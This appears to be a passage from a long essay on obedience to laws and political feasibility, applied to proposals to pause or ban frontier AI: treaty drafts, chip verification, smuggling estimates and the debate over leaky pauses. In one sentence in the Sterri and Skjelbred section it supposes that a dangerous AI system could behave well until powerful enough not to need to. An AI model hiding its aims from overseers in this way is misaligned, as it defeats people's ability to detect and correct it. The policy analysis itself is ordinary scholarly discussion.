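The ban is the same in every row. Becker thought a government should minimise the total cost of crime, including the cost of catching and punishing offenders, which usually means tolerating some crime. In the example, the last farmers to obey are those who profit most from spraying. If they also poison the most workers, the last $167,000 the government spends may do more good per dollar than the rest.

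Raising the fine looks cheaper, but it may deter fewer farmers than expected. In theory, 200 inspections with a fine of $150,000 would deter as many farmers as 1,000 with the lower fine. But a farmer who owns only $30,000 can't pay more than that, and prison is expensive. Juries may refuse to ruin someone over a small offence. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a harsher penalty does.

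A penalty can even weaken people's other reasons to obey. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but saw the fine as payment for the extra time.

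### When people obey if others do

Becker's farmer doesn't care what other farmers do, but many people are *conditional cooperators*, who do their part if enough others do theirs. In a 2001 experiment by Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr, participants chose how much to pay into a shared fund for each amount the others might pay. About half paid more when the others paid more, and nearly a third paid nothing no matter what the others did.

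The same law can have two stable levels of obedience when some people are conditional cooperators, who obey only if they expect enough others to. Suppose 20% of farmers will obey the pesticide ban whatever happens and 20% will spray whatever happens. The other 60% will obey only if they expect at least half of all farmers to obey. If farmers expect 60% obedience, the conditional group obeys and the total is 80%. If they expect 40%, the conditional group sprays and only 20% obey. Either level will then persist, because farmers will expect the same level of obedience they saw the year before.

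A pessimistic forecast can therefore help cause the low obedience it predicts. If the government predicts 40% obedience and farmers believe it, only 20% will obey. If it predicts 60% and they believe it, 80% will obey.

The difference may determine whether the ban does good. Suppose farmers who disobey switch to a smuggled pesticide that is twice as poisonous, and full obedience would be worth 100 before enforcement costs of 20. After those costs, the ban is worth 40 at 80% obedience and −80 at 20%. Its expected effect is positive only if the chance of reaching 80% obedience is more than two thirds.

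Enforcement can also do more here than Becker's model implies. If inspectors can frighten another 30% of farmers into obeying for one season, half of all farmers will obey. The rest of the conditional group will obey the next year, and most of the inspections can stop. A legislature that expected to pay for those inspections every year would overestimate the cost of the law.

Optimism doesn't always work, though. If 55% of farmers would spray regardless of what the others did, obedience could never reach half, and the conditional group would soon find that out. A forecaster can avoid misleading anyone by saying that 80% will probably obey if most farmers expect the others to, and that 20% will obey otherwise.

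Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested how signs affected theft at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing pieces of fossil wood. They put out marked pieces beside different signs. Visitors stole nearly 8% of the pieces when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, and less than 2% when a sign simply asked them not to take any.

A law can also change what people think of those who break it, as Sunstein hoped, but their disapproval helps enforce the law only if they notice the offence and mind it. When Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004, well over 90% of premises soon complied, although inspectors could visit only occasionally. Everyone in a pub can see a smoker, and the ban gave annoyed customers a reason to complain. People who drank during Prohibition were often just as visible, but their companions were drinking too.

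### The chance of success if someone tries

Philosophers' accounts of political feasibility rely on Estlund's distinction between what people can't do and what they won't do. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* describes an account that he and Geoffrey Brennan proposed in 2007, in which a result is feasible for someone who would be reasonably likely to achieve it if they tried. Under this account, it was feasible for the Australian government to process refugees in Australia instead of offshore, although the government was strongly inclined not to. But it wasn't feasible for the government to eradicate recreational drugs, because it would almost certainly have failed however hard it tried.

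In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith separate hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, from soft ones, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture. Hard constraints make a result impossible, while soft constraints only make it less likely and may weaken over time. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) measures the feasibility of a result by how likely it is if the person trying to bring it about takes the *best* action available to her. For example, the feasibility of someone breaking a window depends on what would happen if she threw a brick at it, not if she stared at it.

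On this account, other people's motivation counts as a soft constraint but a person's own doesn't. A pesticide ban is less feasible for a legislature if farmers are stubborn, but not if the legislature itself is reluctant to pay for inspectors. Enoch drew a similar distinction between Professor Procrastinate and his assistant.

Because feasibility depends on the best available action, it can be much higher than the chance that a particular bill will succeed. In the deterrence example, 75% of farmers would obey if the government inspected 1,000 farms, so widespread obedience is quite feasible. But only 15% would obey under a bill that pays for 200 inspections. Someone who defends that bill because widespread obedience is feasible makes much the same mistake as someone who assumes full compliance.

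This kind of account also has trouble with people who can't bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he can't attempt a rescue, though he would easily succeed if he tried. According to *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, assuming that people try ignores whatever prevents them from trying. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) responds by asking separately whether people can decide to act, carry out the action and get the result they want. Workers who would win a strike may be unable to start one, and a legislature that could enforce a ban may be unable to assemble a majority for it.

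Southwood points out that even if every member of a group can do her part, it may not be feasible for them all to act together. When only 20% of farmers obey the ban, each of the others could stop spraying tomorrow, and most would if enough of their neighbours did, but no farmer can bring about that change alone.

Calling a ban infeasible can discourage people from trying to make it work. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, argued that the function of feasibility judgements is to determine which actions are worth deliberating about. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, replies that people also use them to predict outcomes, compare options and allocate blame. A critic who calls a ban infeasible may mean only that many people would disobey it. If legislators take the critic to mean that the ban isn't worth discussing, they won't look for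 a version that more people would obey.

What is feasible also changes. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class and learn. A government with no inspectors can train some before it enacts a ban. Gilabert thinks people can have a duty to expand what they are able to achieve, and he warns against both "naive idealism" and "conservative realism". He gives the example of strikers who must choose between demanding a 20% raise, with little chance of success, and a 10% raise that they would very probably get. If they are desperately poor, they have good reason to ask for 10%.

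However, expanding what is feasible uses up money and effort. In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) discusses Wiens's objection that two goals may each be feasible alone but not together. Silva would assess each goal by itself and then ask which combination people have the resources to achieve. He grants that a small group of volunteers may have to choose between electoral reform and health care, but points out that members of Congress need far fewer resources to change either.

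### When a weak law leads to a strong one

Supporters of a ban who expect poor obedience at first may still defend it as a step towards a stronger law. How well that defence works depends partly on what makes the first law weak. The Montreal Protocol began modestly in 1987, requiring industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, as companies were developing substitutes, governments agreed to phase out these CFCs completely. Prohibition, by contrast, outlawed almost an entire trade at once, with only about 1,500 federal agents to enforce it at first. Americans repealed it after 14 years and have never seriously considered another national ban on alcohol.

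These two cases differ in many other ways, but conditional cooperation suggests why a modest law might be a better start than a sweeping one. People who have seen their neighbours obey a modest law have some reason to expect them to obey a stricter one, while people who have seen their neighbours ignore a sweeping law will expect further disobedience.

A law can also make later laws easier or harder to pass and enforce. Companies that have paid to comply often want the government to make their competitors comply, and they can come to support a stronger law. A widely broken law leaves behind smugglers who know the routes and officials who are used to bribes.

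Suppose a weak ban would do 50 units of harm before a strong law could replace it, and the strong law would do 300 units of good. Without the weak ban, the chance of getting the strong law is 10%. The weak ban is worth enacting only if it raises that chance above about 27%, because 300 × (0.27 − 0.10) is roughly 50. If its failure instead convinces voters that such bans never work, and the chance falls to 5%, the weak ban does a net harm of 65 units. An advocate who calls a bill "a start" therefore has to estimate how likely the next step is with the bill and without it.

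### A nearby improvement or a distant ideal

Rawls wanted the ideal to serve as a long-term target as well as a benchmark. Philosophers often explain why a target might be necessary by comparing societies to points in a mountain range, where greater height means greater justice. A climber who always walks uphill may end up on a small hill and have to go down before reaching the highest peak.

Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that people can predict the effects of small changes to their own society fairly well but know much less about very different societies. Pursuing the ideal may therefore mean giving up a fairly certain nearby improvement for a distant one that might not exist.

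A law requiring owners to lock up their guns would probably save some children's lives. But it might make private gun ownership seem more acceptable, and so make a complete ban less likely. Suppose the storage law would save ten lives a year for 30 years, and a complete ban would eventually save 3,000. Opposing the storage law for the sake of the ban makes sense only if doing so raises the chance of the ban by more than ten percentage points. It is hard to see how anyone could know whether it would. Gaus draws on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which suggests that even the best forecasters do little better than chance at predicting social events much more than ten years ahead.

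The ideal may also change along the way, and Karl Popper warned that earlier steps may then turn out to have led away from the new one. Some defenders of ideal theory answer that the target can be incomplete and open to revision. This makes an ideal easier to describe, but it is a poor reason to sacrifice lives now for a target that its supporters expect to abandon. Popper's warning applies less to a single policy such as a ban on private guns, because a country without them is much easier to describe than a perfectly just society.

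A better reply is that ignoring the long term is also risky, because some measures work only in combination. Buying back guns may achieve little if smugglers can replace them, and a legislature that passes the popular buy-back first may lose the support it needs for border controls, so someone has to consider the whole plan before choosing the first step.

Legislators can do this without committing themselves to a distant goal. They can try a ban in one province, collect data and set a date on which the law will expire unless they renew it. An expiry date makes a failed law easier to get rid of, but it may also make the law more likely to fail. Farmers who think a pesticide ban will last only three years may store their sprayers and wait, and chemical companies may not bother to develop a substitute.

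### Waiting for events

Sometimes supporters of a ban can do little to increase obedience until something else changes. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred think humanity may need a long-lasting international ban on advanced AI research to survive. They believe governments couldn't sustain such a ban now, but that mass unemployment caused by AI could create enough support to enforce one.

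Sterri and Skjelbred are responding to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban. They object that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one might come too late. There might also be no warning if a dangerous system behaved well until it was powerful enough not to need to. Job losses are harder to explain away, and they would also bring in trade unions, which have experience of organising across borders, and perhaps small businesses.

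Sterri and Skjelbred think that a ban on *using* AI, enacted before workers felt threatened, would succeed only temporarily at best. Investors could keep paying for research while they waited for the ban to collapse. The systems would become more capable, and the temptation to use them would grow. When the ban ended, companies would suddenly release systems that nobody had tested gradually in the real world, so a weak early law could be worse than a delay.

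Sterri and Skjelbred accept an unpleasant implication of the strategy. Workers are more likely to unite if automation comes as a sudden shock, so supporters of a ban might have to encourage faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They call this "ethically dubious" but think it is better than exploiting accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

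Sterri and Skjelbred's forecast depends on AI replacing many workers before it becomes dangerous. They think it probably will, because companies need profitable products to attract investment. The shock also has to be sudden, since they argue that gradual job losses tend to divide workers, who may blame themselves for not learning new skills. But they note that businesses seem to have been slow to adopt AI so far.

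Even angry workers might not demand a ban on research. A union could protect its members' jobs by winning limits on how employers use AI, and Sterri and Skjelbred themselves say such limits wouldn't stop companies from developing more powerful systems.

Their plan also assumes that its own supporters will be highly obedient. They treat the people working on AI safety as nearly a single agent that follows the chosen strategy almost perfectly, because they think this helps show what individuals should do when others don't cooperate. But some of these people would have to speed up automation while others built an alliance with the workers it harmed, possibly in secret. If only the first group did its part, automation would speed up and there would be no ban.

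## What proposals to stop or slow frontier AI assume about evasion

Proposals to stop or slow frontier AI differ in how much compliance they assume. Some describe a world in which nobody builds a dangerous system but leave open how to bring it about. Others assume that companies and governments will cheat. Proposals also differ in how long the restriction would last. A pause is meant to end on a certain date or when a condition is met, while a ban has no set end.

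### A goal without an enforcer

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. According to the text in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the signatories want a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. The prohibition would end once those conditions were met, so it is technically a pause, though it could last for decades.

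The statement has no enforcer, no measure of progress towards superintelligence and no penalty for a country that goes ahead. A declaration of purpose doesn't need these. Someone may sign it because they think nobody ought to build superintelligence yet, and on Estlund's view that can be true even if some company is certain to build it. But the statement gives nobody a rule to obey or evade. A signatory who wants a particular treaty still has to predict how governments would respond to it.

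The institute had made a more specific request in March 2023, when it asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers did not pause, and their systems are now far more capable than GPT-4.

### A treaty designed against cheating

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that advocates a halt, published the sort of treaty that the statement would need, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and expect some countries to stay out and some members to cheat.

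Their main limit is on training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. They measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

| Computing used for training | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
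| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The 10²⁴ limit is slightly below the training compute developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They describe their figures as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

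Governments could enforce the limit only if they knew where the chips were, so the draft gives them 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and start monitoring it. With 16 H100s, someone could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is therefore in the range where they expect enforcement to be hardest. They hope that sales records, informants and the slowness of small clusters will make up for this.

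The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because those would let people do more with fewer chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Each country would have to punish banned research severely enough to deter it. A country that broke the treaty could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips, and as a last resort other members could take "drastic actions" in self-defence.

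The treaty's provision for short-notice inspections looks weak. A member that suspects another of hiding something can request one, but the Executive Council must agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto action over biological weapons. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft encourages it to use.

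The draft treaty assumes that two governments badly want it to work, though not that everyone will obey it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government wants this yet. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. They also admit that it is hard to predict how well the treaty would stop a secret project run by a member state.

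### Requests for coordination

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for much less. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the letter, likewise reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request to prepare for later coordination.

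The letter includes no limit that anyone could break. Its premise is that companies and countries can't slow down alone because they are competing, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies each value the possible outcomes like this:

| What the company does | Value if the other slows down | Value if the other races |
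| --- | --- | --- |
| Slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, even though both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each.

Verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement keep it, can change this. Suppose that both companies promise to slow down and that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*. If they do, the other company starts racing too. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 from keeping the promise if *d* is above one third. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every cheat.

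Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made inspectors the first step of a plan two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He doesn't want them to stop training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives the steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
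2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step could work for companies that let the evaluators in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to let them in. The second step may be illegal without government help, since antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to do. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, faced the same legal problem. If a company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would pause some of its work, and the other companies would pause theirs while somebody investigated.

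Companies could also appear to slow down while continuing their research in private. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, endorsed Amodei's essay but said research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies might instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would help prevent misuse by outsiders, but it would do little about one of Amodei's main worries, that AI systems are helping to build their successors, because a company can use an unreleased model for that.

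Some evidence suggests that a government can hold back releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials examined its capabilities. But both companies are American and wanted to sell these models openly, so the cases show little about whether a government could detect secret training.

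Governments have so far been less keen than the companies on slowing down. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold China back. Amodei had given China some reason to think so, since he wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and supports keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China. This approach would limit the harm if China refused to cooperate, but it also makes cooperation less attractive to China.

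Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that companies should police themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still favour rules that keep it ahead.

Amodei turned to legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei offers five principles as the minimum for an effective law. A law could bind companies that hadn't volunteered, but only those within the legislature's jurisdiction. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China on AI to prepare verification measures.

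### Promises that companies make for themselves

A company can also promise to stop on its own, in which case it only has to predict whether it will keep its own promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and the company had promised in it to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

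A reasonable argument for this change is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the rivals may build the same dangerous system a few months later with less care. Enoch defends this kind of reasoning, which treats other people's expected behaviour as part of the circumstances. The old promise also had little value if Anthropic was going to abandon it under pressure.

But if every company adopts the new rule and three of them are within a few weeks of each other, none has to pause, however dangerous their next models look, because none has a significant lead. Each can truthfully blame the others, although all of them are causing the problem. A company that is a year ahead has to pause only until the others get close. The rule therefore requires the least when the race is closest, which is probably when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

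Mowshowitz argues that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too. Its competitors will cite its decision to keep going as one of their reasons for doing the same.

### Whether anyone could check

Any commitment beyond a private promise requires some way of checking compliance. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks plans to limit AI development fail on this point. He supports some regulation of how people *use* AI, but *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that restricting development is different because inspectors would have almost nothing to find.

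Koonin ranks three technologies by how easy they are to detect. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, because they need uranium or plutonium and large plants that satellites and air samples can reveal. Biological weapons come next. They need only a laboratory, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinates its population against an unusual germ may reveal its plans. He puts AI last because its methods are published, its chips are on sale, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He writes that training a fairly large model on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather, and concludes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

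Scher and colleagues start instead from the fact that very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, mostly using a process that probably only two or three of its plants can run. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could monitor production fairly easily and that nobody could secretly copy it.

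Koonin writes that AI has no physical chokepoints but doesn't discuss how concentrated chip-making is, which is a serious gap. Barnett (2026), one of the researchers behind the MIRI draft, writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. That many chips won't fit in a home, and the building that houses them uses a great deal of electricity. A customer who rents them has to deal with a cloud company, which a government could order to keep records.

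Koonin's argument is stronger for finished models. Barnett notes that a finished model can run on a few chips, and that the leading open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Developers make many copies during training and have no way to prove to a rival that they have deleted them all. Advocates and opponents of a halt therefore agree that governments would struggle to contain a dangerous model once it existed, but they disagree about whether governments could stop someone from training it.

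Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, though. Inspectors might use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see if the results match. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Chips that report on their own use would make this easier, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable versions could take two to five years to develop. Until then, the owner would have to let inspectors into the building or switch the chips off.

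Governments may refuse to let inspectors in, especially at military sites. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Koonin argues that countries keep agreements when they give up little by doing so and break them otherwise, and he expects them to gain more from cheating on AI than on carbon emissions. In the example of two companies, suppose that racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 10 − 9*d*, where *d* is the chance of being caught, and inspectors have to catch at least 78% of cheats to make cheating worth less than complying.

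He also predicts that democracies would keep an agreement openly while authoritarian states could hide their research, so the agreement would restrain "their competitors" instead of the states that cause most concern. This is Huemer's argument about gun bans applied to countries. It is strongest against an agreement without inspections and weakens if each side can see the other's chips.

Koonin's comparison also assumes that the winner of the race benefits. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that believed this might value racing alone at 2 or less, and then it would prefer to slow down with its rival even if it could cheat without being caught. So the amount of verification a treaty needs depends on what governments believe about the danger. If one side is terrified and the other thinks the fear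 is exaggerated, the sceptical side has the stronger motive to cheat.

Koonin's remaining objection is that restraint would deprive people of better medicines, harvests and weather forecasts, so voters wouldn't support it for long. The MIRI draft partly answers this by allowing people to keep using existing models and to develop specialised ones. People would still miss any benefits that only more capable general models could bring.

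### Chips, algorithms and open models

How much evasion to expect depends partly on three quantities. Many estimates of these come from people who have taken a position on the policy, and some are already old for a fast-moving field.

The first is the number of chips that escape the authorities. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide what they ship. The report argued for stricter enforcement of American export controls, which are one country's rules. A treaty with Chinese and American inspectors might catch more chips, or might give people more reason to hide them.

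Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. A 99% success rate is therefore much less safe than it sounds. Suppose governments found 99% of those 140,000 chips, and the other 1,400 were as powerful as H100s and in one place. If 16 H100s take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, 1,400 would take about eight days. In reality, hidden chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous with 2025 methods.

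Barnett reports estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The lower figure matches a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. One of the sources for the range is by Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's first author.

The difference between 3 and 60 matters enormously. Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP today. If research continued at a steady rate, the computing needed would fall below the draft's two main limits after this many years:

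| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to reach 10²² FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Developers could legally train such a model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP if the inspectors approved, and with less than 10²² FLOP they wouldn't need approval. The coalition could lower its limits, but it would then have to look for smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps for home computers. This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate.

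A hidden stock of AI chips might also become more dangerous as it ages. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the stock would shrink if nobody could add to it, but better methods could more than make up for the loss. If half the chips wore out in three years while methods improved threefold each year, the remaining chips could do about 13.5 times as much as the full stock could at the start.

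The third quantity is how far the leaders are ahead of other developers, including those who publish open models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Both estimates are based on test scores, and an open model that matches a closed one on tests may do worse on real work.

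Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they expected the next developer to need a couple of years to catch up. Romero, writing after Amodei's September essay, thinks two American companies have pulled so far ahead that China is unlikely to threaten their position soon. Each view may have been right when it was written.

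Amodei hopes a slowdown would gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability. If American companies were only six months ahead and China didn't slow down, a slowdown among democracies couldn't gain that much time without giving up the lead he wants to preserve. His plan therefore needs a longer lead, controls that slow China down, or China's agreement.

### How delay could weaken enforcement

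Many of these quantities are changing, so a treaty that governments could enforce today may be unenforceable later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to halt AI development if they later decided that they should, and he concludes that they could lose the ability without noticing. He doesn't argue there that they should halt it now.

He describes four ways this could happen. Chips could spread so widely that nobody can find enough of them. Limits on training could stop working because methods improve or developers learn to train powerful models across many small groups of chips. Someone could train a dangerous model, after which governments would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its development. And restraint could become politically impossible, for instance because people depend on AI, companies lobby against limits, or the United States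 and China go to war.

Some of these changes would be much harder to reverse than others. Barnett considers a government's refusal to accept inspections reversible, since a new leader or a serious accident might change its mind. He also considers weak enforcement and the growing influence of AI companies reversible. Finding chips that have already spread would be difficult. Unlearning a published method or recalling a released model would be almost impossible.

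This pattern matters because delay can also help. A few more years might produce better monitoring technology, and more frightening incidents might persuade governments to act. Suppose two governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to a halt this year and an 80% chance of being able to enforce it, so the chance of an enforced halt is 4%. If they wait three years, the chance of agreement might rise to 30% while the chance of being able to enforce it falls to 20%, so the chance of an enforced halt becomes 6%. On these invented figures, waiting is slightly better even though enforcement has become much harder.

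But governments have options between halting now and doing nothing. Barnett recommends that they track AI chips, keep chip-making equipment in few hands, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report what their models can do, and start talking to rivals. If such measures kept the chance of successful enforcement at 50% after three years, the chance of an enforced halt would be 15%. There is a case for protecting the technical conditions for a halt while the politics are unfavourable, because the conditions that waiting might destroy are mostly technical and those it might improve are mostly political.

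The same reasoning counts against simply waiting for mass unemployment to create support for a ban, as Sterri and Skjelbred suggest. By the time AI could replace that many workers, it might also be able to do AI research. Restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less, and a government would have to watch what existing models were doing in every data centre.

Barnett is an advocate, and he can't show when the window would close. He acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He treats this uncertainty as a reason to act early. A sceptic could reply that an argument with no date would have supported early action at any time in the past decade. The sceptic could also object that some of his measures have drawbacks, such as his suggestion to limit how many AI chips small buyers can purchase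 directly, which would make them rent computing from large companies instead.

Early measures would also give governments evidence they now lack. A requirement to register large groups of chips would be far easier to obey than a halt, and inspectors could compare the register with sales records and electricity use. If many owners failed to register, governments would learn, before signing a treaty, that they couldn't rely on finding the chips. Nearly complete registration would be encouraging, but owners willing to list their chips while they can still use them freely might hide them once a halt seemed likely.

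## Whether an incomplete AI pause would be better than none

If some owners hid their chips during a pause, they could keep developing AI in secret, and the world might be in more danger than without a pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause partly for this reason in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She distinguished the ideal pause, which supporters would impose by magic if they could, from the one that existing governments would probably enact. She expected the governments' version to exempt important countries and most work on chips.

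### How a leaky pause could do harm

The companies most likely to obey a pause are the ones that care most about safety, as Scott Alexander pointed out in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of a debate that included Belrose. If governments can't make the others obey, this selective compliance holds back careful developers while careless ones catch up. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to take jobs, perhaps remotely, with laboratories in countries that hadn't paused. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, worried that a badly designed rule would work like an "honor system", so that people who feared the risks would leave AI development to people who didn't.

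AI development might also become harder to see. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and that legal ones would exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by building a model that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

Ending a pause could also create risks. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.5 years, a 16-fold increase over ten years. If governments limited training but not chips, and then lifted the limits all at once, developers could suddenly train much more powerful models. People in the debate call this build-up of computing power a compute overhang. Belrose thought a sudden jump would be more dangerous than gradual progress, which lets researchers learn from one system's mistakes before they build the next and use well-tested systems to help check new ones.

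Enforcement could be dangerous too. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) estimated a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Temporary bans can last longer than planned. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

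Matthew Barnett thought a long pause would be very hard to keep up. Governments can't stop a few countries from becoming tax havens, and a country that broke an AI pause might gain far more than a tax haven does. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000% might delay AI by only about a decade. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He said he was uncertain about this and didn't claim to know whether a brief pause would do good or harm.

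### What has changed since 2023

Some of these objections apply more to the 2023 proposals than to recent ones. The MIRI draft covers chips and research as well as training, so it would allow a smaller overhang. Even in 2023, a commenter on Belrose's essay complained that nobody was proposing to pause and then remove every limit at once.

Belrose also feared that a pause would leave safety researchers experimenting on models no better than GPT-4. If a pause began now, they would have far more capable models, which are probably more like the dangerous ones they want to understand, but they still couldn't study the next generation.

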